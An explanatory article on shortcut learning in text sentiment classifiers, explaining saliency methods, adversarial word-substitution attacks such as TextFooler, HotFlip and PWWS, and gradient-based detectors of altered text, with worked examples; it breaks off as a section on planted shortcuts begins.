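# Shortcut learning in text classifiers: what saliency methods and adversarial edits reveal

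## What are shortcuts, saliency scores and adversarial edits?

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, or labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that judge whether a film review is favourable. Many classifiers score very well on standard tests but still make errors that no careful reader would make. For instance, replacing one word in a review with a near-synonym may change the label. Researchers study such errors with two tools. A saliency method scores each word of a text by its influence on the classifier's output. An adversarial edit changes a few words so that the classifier makes a mistake. Used together, these tools can show which words a classifier depends on. It is harder to establish why it depends on them, and whether this means it does not understand the text.

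### How a classifier learns and reads

Developers build a modern classifier from labelled texts instead of writing its rules by hand. They split the texts into a training set and a test set. For each training text, the model computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a standard function turns these logits into probabilities. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct label. After many rounds, developers measure the model's accuracy on the test set, which was not used in training.

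Before a text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In the simplest arrangement, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), the embeddings start as random numbers and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Such a model therefore learns about a word only from the training texts that contain it, and the embedding of a word that occurs twice barely changes from its random start. Some models do not keep rare words at all. One of the film-review classifiers in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) keeps only the 20,000 most frequent tokens and replaces all others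 with a single placeholder.

This research often uses two kinds of model, LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and BERT. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and updates a running summary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the tokens together, so its representation of each token depends on the others. It is trained on a large body of unlabelled text before it is trained on labelled examples, so it has already learned something about words that are rare in the labelled data.

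Two collections of film reviews also recur. Socher and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from reviews and had three people judge the sentiment of every phrase in them. SST-2 is the version of that collection with only positive and negative labels. *GLUE* (2018), a set of nine language-understanding tasks, uses SST-2 with labels for whole sentences only. IMDb consists of full reviews, and Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page lists 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, all "highly polar". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports that SST-2 texts average 20 tokens and IMDb reviews about ten times that. Its LSTM labelled 87.8% of the SST-2 test sentences and 91.9% of the IMDb reviews correctly, and its BERT model labelled 93.1% and 93.5% correctly.

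### Shortcuts

Accuracies like these can overstate what a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules give the right answers on a test set from the same source as the training set, so accuracy on that set can't show which rule the network learned.

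Geirhos and colleagues call the position rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For text, Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that the model learned from its training data and that should not be expected to hold if the data change slightly.

The best-known case in film reviews involves numeric ratings. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of IMDb reviews, and it reached 95.9% test accuracy. They then built a second model to search for small edits that would reverse the classifier's predictions. One review praised the acting, the depth of the characters and the comic moments, and ended with "7/10". When the editing model changed the 7 to a 4 and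 left all the praise in place, the classifier classified the review as negative.

Because one review is weak evidence, Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 test reviews for which a very small edit was enough to change the classifier's prediction. They counted which tokens the edits removed or inserted more often than the tokens' ordinary frequency would predict. Ratings ranked near the top, with edits towards a negative prediction removing "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", and edits towards a positive one removing "4/10". Ross and colleagues concluded that the classifier may ignore the content of a review when a score is present. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post on the work of Bastings and colleagues, Filippova and Ebert (2022) make the stronger claim that "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive prediction even when the rest of the review has become negative.

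This rule works so well because the IMDb labels come from the reviewers' own scores. According to a copy of the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, a review counts as negative if its author gave the film 4 out of 10 or less and as positive at 7 or more. A score typed into the text therefore reveals the label. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found such a pattern in at least 12% of the reviews. For most of the others, the classifier has to rely on other features.

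Some of the cues a classifier learns are genuine, meaning that they bear on the correct label. Others are superficial correlates, or spurious cues, which go with a label in the training data but have no bearing on what the label means. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the label would still apply if only that feature changed. A horror film may draw worse reviews than a romance, but changing the genre does not change whether the reviewer liked the film, so genre is a superficial correlate of sentiment. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, give "Spielberg" as another example. If the name occurs mostly in favourable reviews, a model may learn to answer "positive" whenever it appears. The same researchers also tested Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not necessarily more resistant to shortcuts.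 Words like "awful", by contrast, are genuine cues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that sentiment words go with the label because they are what the task measures.

On this test the numeric rating is a genuine cue. When Kaushik and colleagues paid people to reverse the sentiment of reviews without needless changes, altering the star rating was one of their common edits. The "7 out of 10" classifier is flawed because it gives the rating so much weight that it can override a page of prose. A shortcut therefore need not rely on a superficial correlate, and this distinction matters later.

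Not every correlation in the data becomes a shortcut in the model. Ravuru and Srivastava selected words strongly correlated with one label in SST-2 and IMDb, then had a language model rewrite texts to remove such a word while keeping the sentiment. The BERT classifier's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average. This result comes from a single training run, but it shows that counting how often words and labels occur together is not enough to establish what a model uses.

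### Saliency scores and faithfulness

A saliency method scores each token in a text by its influence on a trained classifier's output. These scores are also called attributions or input salience. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a token's embedding. Others hide tokens and record how the prediction changes. Developers usually view the scores as coloured highlights over the text.

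Saliency methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues ran four common ones on the same BERT classifier and sentence, which contained the name "eastwood". One method ranked the name as the most important token, another ranked it last, and a third ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of judging films by who is in them could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

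The developer needs faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the model actually uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task.

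The distinction matters most in the search for shortcuts. If a method highlights "awful" in a hostile review, readers will accept the explanation even if the classifier actually used the "2/10" at the end. If it highlights "eastwood", either the classifier relies on an odd cue or the method is wrong, and the highlighting alone doesn't show which.

### Adversarial edits

An adversarial edit changes a text so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example of a very small edit in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A BERT classifier correctly labelled as negative a review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made the classifier label the review positive.

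Programs find these edits automatically. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called TextFooler, which works in two steps. First, it ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Then it goes down the ranking and tries substitutes for each word from up to 50 close neighbours in a set of embeddings designed for finding synonyms, excluding any that are the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure. It keeps replacing words until the predicted label changes or the words run out. Against a BERT classifier on IMDb, TextFooler cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

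That figure should be discounted, because the definition requires edits to preserve meaning, which a program cannot easily check. If an edit changes the meaning, the classifier may be right to change its answer. One TextFooler edit that Morris and colleagues reproduce turned "riveting" into "baffling". They asked people to rate whether the edits preserved meaning, and TextFooler's averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". When they tightened the program's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of how brittle a classifier is, though individual edits can still be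 informative if someone reads them.

Ross and colleagues use a broader kind of edit, which they call contrastive. A contrastive edit only has to change the classifier's output, and it may change the true label too. Swapping "enjoyable" for "annoying" would be contrastive but not adversarial.

Every substitution removes a word the classifier relied on and adds a word that may mislead it. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A RoBERTa classifier was 99.9% confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. An attack program replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the prediction changed to negative, with 56.3% confidence. It is doubtful whether a person would still read the edited sentence as positive. The attack replaced everyday words of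 praise, which are genuine cues, with words that hardly any reviewer uses. The prediction may have changed because the praise was gone or because the new words pushed it towards negative, and most likely both contributed.

Deleting the original word without inserting the substitute helps to separate the effects of the two changes. If deletion alone flips the prediction, losing the original word was enough; TextFooler's importance score treats such words as a special case. If the prediction flips only when the substitute is inserted, the substitute contributed to the change. A saliency method run on the original text scores the original word but not the substitute, which requires a second run on the edited text. A claim such as "adversarial edits exploit rare words" can therefore be true of the substitutes but false of the words they replace.

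### Three explanations

A classifier may be so sensitive to these particular words because they are rare. If a word appears only a few times in the training data, the model has little chance to learn how it affects a text, and its response to the word may be close to arbitrary. Mozes and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the case of substitutes. Across all the attacks and both datasets they examined, substitutes were on average less frequent in the training data than the words they replaced.

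Another answer is that the words are superficial correlates of the label, like "Spielberg" or the genre of the film. The model has learned these correlations from the training data, so it responds to the words systematically. An adversarial edit exploits this by inserting a word correlated with the wrong label or removing one correlated with the right label.

The remaining answer is a capability failure, in which the model cannot interpret the text correctly, whatever cues it contains. Socher and colleagues discuss a sentence about a film that "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". A model that ignores word order cannot apply the "doesn't" to everything that follows it, though the words themselves are neither rare nor spurious. Ross and colleagues found a possible case of a different kind in a reading-comprehension model. In the passage, a shaken passenger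 thanks his friend for "those two trips" in a small plane, meaning his first and his last, and the model answered that he had flown twice. They suggest, as a hypothesis for developers to check, that the model may be unable to handle non-literal language.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A word that occurs three times in the training data may occur in three negative reviews by luck, making it both rare and a superficial correlate. A model that cannot handle negation will still get most reviews right by weighing favourable words against unfavourable ones, so a missing capability can lead a model to rely on shortcuts. But a classifier that can follow a review's argument may also rely on a shortcut, such as the "7/10" at the bottom, because the rating was nearly always right during training.

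## How well do gradients show which words an edit can exploit?

An attacker who wants to change a classifier's answer has to decide which words to replace and what to replace them with. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of possible edits as (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 for a text of W words with T substitutes each. For a 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word, that is more than 10²⁰. Attack programs therefore use saliency scores to decide which words to try first. Defenders can use the same scores to look for altered words in a suspect text. Both uses assume that high-scoring words matter to the edit, and whether they do depends on which saliency score is used.

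### What each score measures

Several of the scores start from a gradient. If xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word and f is the logit of the label in question, the gradient gᵢ is a list of numbers, one for each entry of xᵢ. Each number is the rate at which f changes when that entry increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass, a calculation that runs through the model from output to input, produces the gradients for all the words.

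The simplest score is the magnitude, or length, of the gradient:

‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢₙ²)

Gradient magnitude, ‖gᵢ‖, is the largest first-order change in the logit f that a unit step in embedding space can produce. If we ignore curvature, moving the embedding by a small step d changes f by gᵢ · d, which equals ‖gᵢ‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step. For a step of length 1, this is largest when the step points the same way as the gradient, because then cos θ = 1 and the change is ‖gᵢ‖. Gradient magnitude is never negative, so it can't show whether the word raises or lowers the logit. It also doesn't account for whether any real word lies in the gradient's direction.

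Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding itself:

gᵢ · xᵢ

Here the step is d = −xᵢ, which moves the embedding to zero. The estimated change in f is −gᵢ · xᵢ, so gᵢ · xᵢ is a signed estimate of the word's contribution, meaning how much the logit would fall if the embedding were set to zero. The estimate is exact if the logit is a weighted sum of the embeddings' entries. In other models it can be badly wrong, partly because a zero vector is not the same as a missing word.

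Integrated gradients replaces the zero vector with an explicit baseline b, a neutral input chosen by the researcher, and measures the gradient at m points on the straight line from the baseline to the real text:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

With enough steps, the scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(b). The averaging deals with saturation, where a well-trained model's gradients shrink towards zero around the real input even though the words matter. The baseline can be a vector of zeros, the embedding of a placeholder, or the padding that fills out short texts. Bastings and colleagues found that for BERT the choice of baseline mattered far more than whether they used 100 steps or 1,000.

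Other scores need no gradient. They change the text and run the classifier again:

deletion score = f(x) − f(x without word i)

masking score = f(x) − f(x with a placeholder in position i)

TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's confidence, rather than its logit. These scores measure the change in output instead of estimating it, and they work on a model whose internals are hidden. They require one run of the model per word, and they can miss redundant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a positive answer, deleting one changes little, so both get low scores.

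LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides several words at a time. It makes many copies of the text with random words masked, records the classifier's output yⱼ for each copy j, and fits a linear model to the results by minimising

Σⱼ πⱼ (yⱼ − θ₀ − Σᵢ θᵢzⱼᵢ)²

where zⱼᵢ is 1 if copy j keeps word i and 0 if it does not. The weight πⱼ is larger for copies closer to the original, and most versions add a penalty for complicated solutions. The fitted coefficient θᵢ is the score of word i. Because some copies lose both "superb" and "wonderful", LIME can give credit to both. Bastings and colleagues used up to 3,000 copies per text, so the method is slow.

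### An example with two words

Suppose that embeddings have only two entries and that f is the logit for "positive". The text contains "smart" and "film", with the embeddings and gradients below.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient magnitude | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| smart | (1, 2) | (0.5, −0.2) | √(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.54 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| film | (2, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

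Gradient magnitude ranks "smart" first, while gradient times input ranks "film" first. The rankings differ because the logit is more sensitive to small changes in the embedding of "smart", but "film" contributes more to the logit at the current embeddings. A developer who wants to know why the classifier answered "positive" therefore has reason to look at "film", while an attacker has more reason to look at "smart", provided that a suitable substitute exists.

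### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker does not move an embedding by one unit or set it to zero. The attacker replaces xᵢ with the embedding x′ of another word, so the step is x′ − xᵢ, and the first-order estimate of the change in the logit is

Δf ≈ (x′ − xᵢ) · gᵢ

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack based on this estimate, mainly for classifiers that read text letter by letter. The 2017 paper derives the estimate from one-hot vectors, which have a position for every symbol in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing symbol a with symbol b subtracts 1 at a's position and adds 1 at b's, so the estimated change is the derivative at b minus the derivative at a. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings, so the derivative at b equals b's embedding dotted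 with gᵢ, and the difference between the two derivatives is the formula above. The attack applies the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss rises as the probability of the correct label falls, so the best substitution is the one with the largest estimated increase. *OutFlip* (2021) gives the same estimate for whole words and accepts only substitutes that are similar to the original and have the same part of speech.

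In the example, suppose that "smart" has a possible substitute at (0, 3). The step is (0, 3) − (1, 2) = (−1, 1), and its dot product with the gradient is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. If the logit for "positive" was 0.5, it falls to about −0.2. With two labels and a single logit, the probability of "positive" drops from 62% to 45%, so the predicted label changes.

The estimate is the sum of −(xᵢ · gᵢ), for removing the old word, and x′ · gᵢ, for inserting the new one. These are −0.1 and −0.6 here, so most of the estimated fall comes from inserting the new word. Gradient times input accounts only for the removal, so it gives little warning about "smart".

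To first order, the gradient's magnitude limits how much a swap of a given length can change the logit. This step has length √2, or about 1.41, so no substitute at that distance could lower the logit by more than 1.41 × 0.54 ≈ 0.76, and this one comes close. But a substitute at (1.4, 3) would have no first-order effect, because the step (0.4, 1) is perpendicular to the gradient. A large gradient means that moving the embedding in some direction would change the output a lot, but it doesn't show whether any available synonym lies in that direction.

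The swap estimate takes little compute, because one run of the classifier and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. For longer edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several promising partly edited texts at each step, and they recompute the gradients after every change. Against a letter-level classifier of news articles, this attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average.

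Their attack on whole words was much less successful. They required the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the two embeddings (1 means the vectors point the same way), and they excluded very common words and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. This low rate reflects the strict constraints as much as the gradient. In one successful attack, changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier on a hostile sentence that called "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Both words are genuine cues in most reviews, but here they apply only to the title.

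### Where the linear estimate breaks down

A gradient gives the slope of the logit at the current embedding, but a real substitute's embedding may be some distance away. If the logit curves in between, the estimate is wrong, and the error grows with the square of the distance. Suppose that in the example the logit curves upwards with a second derivative of 0.7 in every direction. The curvature then adds ½ × 0.7 × (step length)² = ½ × 0.7 × 2 = 0.7, which cancels the predicted fall of 0.7. For a step a tenth as long, the predicted fall would be 0.07 and the curvature would add only 0.007.

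Making several swaps causes a further problem, because each swap changes the gradients for the remaining words. If "superb" and "wonderful" are each sufficient for a positive answer, the estimated effect of replacing both is close to zero, though replacing both might flip the label. Recomputing the gradients after each swap, as HotFlip does, helps once the search has replaced one of these words, but it doesn't help the search choose the first one to replace.

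The formula is also hard to apply in practice to models like BERT, which split unusual words into pieces. A word with one embedding may have a substitute with three, so there is no single x′ to use. Even plain gradient rankings need a rule for combining pieces. Yoo and colleagues average over them. A detector described below adds them up, which tends to rank words with many pieces higher.

Saturation affects gradients of the probability more than gradients of the logit. With two labels and a single logit, the gradient of the probability p equals the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is about 0.24 when the classifier is 62% confident and 0.001 when it is 99.9% confident. It is the same for every word in the text, so it doesn't change how the words rank. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that switching from logits to probabilities made little difference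 to simple gradient scores but did change integrated gradients, where the factor varies along the path.

### Probability weighted word saliency

An attack can test substitute words directly instead of relying on the linear estimate. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that does this using only the probabilities the classifier returns, without gradients. In the description below, P(x) is the probability of the correct label y.

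1. For each word wᵢ, it collects synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. If the word is a named entity, such as a person or place, it adds one more candidate of the same type, the most frequent name that never occurs in texts with the correct label.
2. It tries each candidate in the original text and keeps the one that lowers P the most. The size of this fall is ΔPᵢ = P(x) − P(x with the best substitute for wᵢ).
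3. It computes the word's saliency, Sᵢ = P(x) − P(x with wᵢ marked as unknown).
4. It turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, φᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ), and scores each word by Hᵢ = φᵢ × ΔPᵢ.
5. It sorts the words by Hᵢ and makes the chosen substitutions in that order, stopping as soon as the label changes.

Suppose three words have saliencies of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, and their best substitutes lower the probability by 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05. Their weights are about 0.38, 0.30 and 0.32, and multiplying these by the drops in probability gives scores of about 0.038, 0.120 and 0.016. PWWS replaces the second word first, even though it is the least salient, because its substitute lowers the probability most.

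Despite its name, PWWS ranks words mostly by the measured effect of their best substitutes, with saliency as a mild adjustment. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, because each is P(x) minus another probability. One word's softmax weight can therefore be at most e ≈ 2.7 times another's. If one word's best substitute is three times as effective as another's, PWWS always ranks that word higher, whatever the saliencies.

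Ren and colleagues compared it with simpler attacks that use the same WordNet synonyms. The table shows classifier accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The CNNs are convolutional networks, which detect patterns in short runs of words or letters.

| Attack (Ren and colleagues) | IMDb, word CNN | IMDb, LSTM | AG News, letter CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.55% | 84.86% | 89.70% |
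| Random synonyms | 45.36% | 37.79% | 67.80% |
| Synonyms chosen by the linear estimate | 37.43% | 14.57% | 72.14% |
| Synonyms chosen by exact probability, in reading order | 10.00% | 3.57% | 58.50% |
| Synonyms chosen by exact probability, most salient words first | 9.64% | 3.93% | 62.45% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 2.00% | 56.30% |

The linear estimate did only somewhat better than chance on the word CNN, and worse than chance on the letter CNN, where swapping a whole word changes many letters at once. Testing each substitute's actual effect helped much more, even when the program went through the words from left to right. Putting the most salient words first added almost nothing and made the results worse in two of the three cases. PWWS's better ordering had its clearest effect on the number of words changed. On the word CNN, PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, while the attack in reading order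 replaced 15.06%.

At least one of PWWS's successes on IMDb relied on the numeric-rating shortcut. In an example from the PWWS paper's appendix, a reviewer told readers not to watch the film and gave it "1/10". A single edit, which put a 7 in the rating, moved the classifier from 83% confident that the review was negative to 90% confident that it was positive, despite the reviewer's closing "huge no-no".

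### Do the scores lead attackers to the right words?

Success rates from different attacks are hard to compare, because an attack with looser rules about substitutes will succeed more often however it ranks the words. Yoo and colleagues held the substitutes and constraints fixed and changed only the search method. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and BERT alone on SNLI, a task in which the model judges how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Five of their attacks rank the words once, then go down the list and choose the most damaging substitute for each word. A sixth, greedy search, doesn't rank the words but tries every substitute for every word at each step and makes the single best swap.

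The table shows how often each attack succeeded with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

| Model and data (Yoo and colleagues) | Random order | Gradient magnitude | Deletion | Unknown-word placeholder | PWWS order | Greedy search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Yelp | 72.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 48.8% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
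| BERT, SNLI | 82.6% | 68.4% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 88.3% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 68.0% | 76.6% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 86.2% | 87.6% |

Gradient magnitude usually beat a random order, but deletion and the placeholder usually beat gradient magnitude. Yoo and colleagues report that these two did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, data and source of substitutes. With HowNet substitutes, the gradient ranking for BERT on SNLI was 14 points worse than random. The same ranking on the same model was slightly better than random with the other two sources of substitutes, so the poor result may be specific to HowNet.

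On the film reviews, deletion and gradient magnitude succeeded against BERT in little more than half of cases, while PWWS and greedy search succeeded in about three quarters. PWWS and greedy search both test the substitutes before choosing which word to change. Scores computed from the original text alone miss many words that have a damaging substitute.

The order also matters less when an attack has fewer substitutes to choose from. With the more tightly constrained WordNet substitutes, the success rates against BERT on Yelp were 53.9% for a random order, 53.7% for the gradient and 54.3% for deletion. A good ranking still reduced the number of words changed. Among the Yelp texts that every method attacked successfully with HowNet substitutes, a random order changed 7.5% of the words, gradient magnitude 5.6%, deletion 5.1% and greedy search 2.5%. The gradient's main advantage is speed. In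 this setting, it needed about half as many runs of the classifier as deletion and a twentieth as many as greedy search.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, found that LIME has no significant advantage over deletion when the attacker can see the classifier's probabilities, even though LIME hides words in combination. They recommend it for attackers who see only the final label. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so deletion gives nearly every word a score of zero. Masking random groups of words changes the label more often, and LIME can rank the words by fitting a linear model to the resulting labels. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, found that LIME beat masking one word at a time, but only on two of their five tasks and only against BERT-like models, and it needed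 many more runs.

Like TextFooler, the attack by Fazla and colleagues often changed the meaning of the text. It replaced words with substitutes that were likely in context according to a language model, and it flipped nearly every prediction in most of their tests. People who read a sample of the edited texts, nearly all of which targeted a single classifier, judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

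*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) describes an attack that ranks words first by importance and later by how exploitable they are. It starts with TextFooler's deletion ranking, which orders words by their contribution to the prediction. As results accumulate, the attack fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the words in an edited text whether the edit will succeed. It then ranks words by their coefficients in that regression.

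### Can defenders find the altered words?

A defender sees only the edited text, so the gradient scores are for the substitute words, not the words they replaced. In the example above, the gradient at "smart" was an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do by replacing it, but the gradient at the new word might still stand out.

*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector runs the classifier on a text, takes the gradient of the loss for the predicted label, and ranks the tokens by gradient magnitude. It then masks the top few tokens, runs the classifier again and squares the change in the classifier's confidence. If the result exceeds a threshold, it flags the text as adversarial. The reasoning is that an attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, so masking them should undo it, whereas an ordinary text has enough other evidence for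 its label to keep the classifier's confidence fairly stable.

Moon and colleagues tested GradMask on RoBERTa, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT against four attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS. Their standard measure was AUROC, the chance that a random altered text scores higher than a random clean one. For RoBERTa on IMDb under TextFooler, GradMask's AUROC was 96.4%, compared with 85.4% for the detector of Mozes and colleagues, which looks for rare words. When set to catch 95% of the altered reviews, GradMask also rejected 6.7% of the clean ones, while the rare-word detector rejected 86.5%. GradMask's lead was smaller on short texts. On SST-2 under PWWS, its AUROC was 85.5% and the rare-word detector's was 85.3%.

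GradMask was less good at identifying which words had changed. On IMDb, its five highest-ranked tokens included 72% of the altered tokens for RoBERTa and 48% for DistilBERT. On AG News, the figures were 49% and 32%. Attacks often alter more than five words of a long text, and then no method could find them all in five guesses. Even so, the detector can evidently recognize an altered text without finding most of the altered words.

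A plausible reason is that attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the classifier unsure of its answer. Moon and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags texts on which the classifier has low confidence. For PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, it had an AUROC of 92.2% on IMDb and 94.4% on AG News, compared with 95.4% and 95.7% for GradMask. On SST-2 it did better than GradMask, with 87.9% against 85.5%. The gradients helped more at strict thresholds. To catch 95% of the altered IMDb reviews, the confidence test had to reject 34% of the clean ones, while GradMask had to reject 9%.

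They also tried masking each token in turn and keeping the one whose loss changed the confidence most. This should find the most important word more reliably than a gradient can. But it was a much worse detector, with an AUROC of 62% on IMDb against 96% for gradient ranking, because it also found influential words in clean texts. On clean AG News texts, the average squared change in confidence was 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 3 when the token was chosen by gradient. The test used only 100 pairs of texts, and 41 is hard to reconcile with the assumption that predictions on clean texts stay the same when a word is removed. If it is right, the word with the largest gradient in a clean text is usually not the one the prediction depends on most. That would help the gradient-based detector, but it would make the same ranking a poor way to explain predictions.

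In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) detect altered text from changes in the model's internal representations instead of its confidence. They average the final representations of all the tokens into one vector, rank the words by importance, and mask the top 20 one at a time. A word's sensitivity is how far masking it turns the vector, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. A bidirectional LSTM takes the importance and sensitivity scores in word order and decides whether someone has altered the text. They tested the method on IMDb, AG News and Yelp with two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The attacks were TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which change words, and DeepWordBug, which changes letters.

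Tuck and Verma's main claim is that altered words are more sensitive to masking than naturally important ones. In their illustration, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in a sentence about a film, and the sensitivity at that position doubles from 0.014 to 0.028. These figures are also the averages across their experiments for words chosen by gradient. But those averages cover all 20 masked words, many of which the attack may have left unchanged. When Tuck and Verma masked random words, the sensitivity was still 1.88 times as high in altered texts as in clean ones, compared with 1.93 times for words chosen by gradient. Twenty random words from a short news item will include a good share of the altered ones, which explains part of this. The simplest reading is still that the whole altered text is less stable. To show that the altered words are especially sensitive, one would need to compare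 them with untouched words in the same text.

The choice of ranking mattered much more for detection. Averaged over the 18 combinations of data, model and attack, the detector was right 88.5% of the time with gradient ranking, 79.1% with attention ranking and 77.5% with random words. Attention ranking, which orders words by the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens, was barely better than random selection. Gradient ranking beat attention ranking in 17 of the 18 combinations.

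Better word selection may not explain all of this lead, because the detector also receives the importance scores. The gradient of the loss grows as the classifier's confidence p in its answer falls. With two labels, its magnitude is that of the logit's gradient multiplied by 1 − p, a factor of 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.45 at 55%. Gradient scores therefore reflect the classifier's confidence, while the random ranking gives every chosen word a score of 1.

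Checking whether the rankings contained the altered words gives more direct evidence. For RoBERTa on Yelp, the top 20 words by gradient included more than 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed between one and six. With attention, the share fell below 40% in the most heavily edited texts. So gradients locate substitutes fairly well, at least in lightly edited reviews. However, an attack program had selected these words for their effect on the classifier, and TextFooler uses its own saliency ranking to select them. The result does not show that gradients would have identified the exploitable words before the attack.

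The detector could sometimes catch an attack without finding the altered words. Tuck and Verma compared the detector's accuracy with how near the top each ranking placed the altered words. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but on IMDb it was 0.26 and not statistically significant. For DeepWordBug's misspellings, the correlation was slightly negative, although the gradient version of the detector caught at least 89% of those attacks on all three datasets.

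## Do saliency methods find a shortcut that researchers have planted?

Researchers need to know which features a classifier relies on before they can judge whether a saliency method is faithful to it. They do not know this for a classifier trained on ordinary data, so they cannot check whether a word like "eastwood" deserves a high score.

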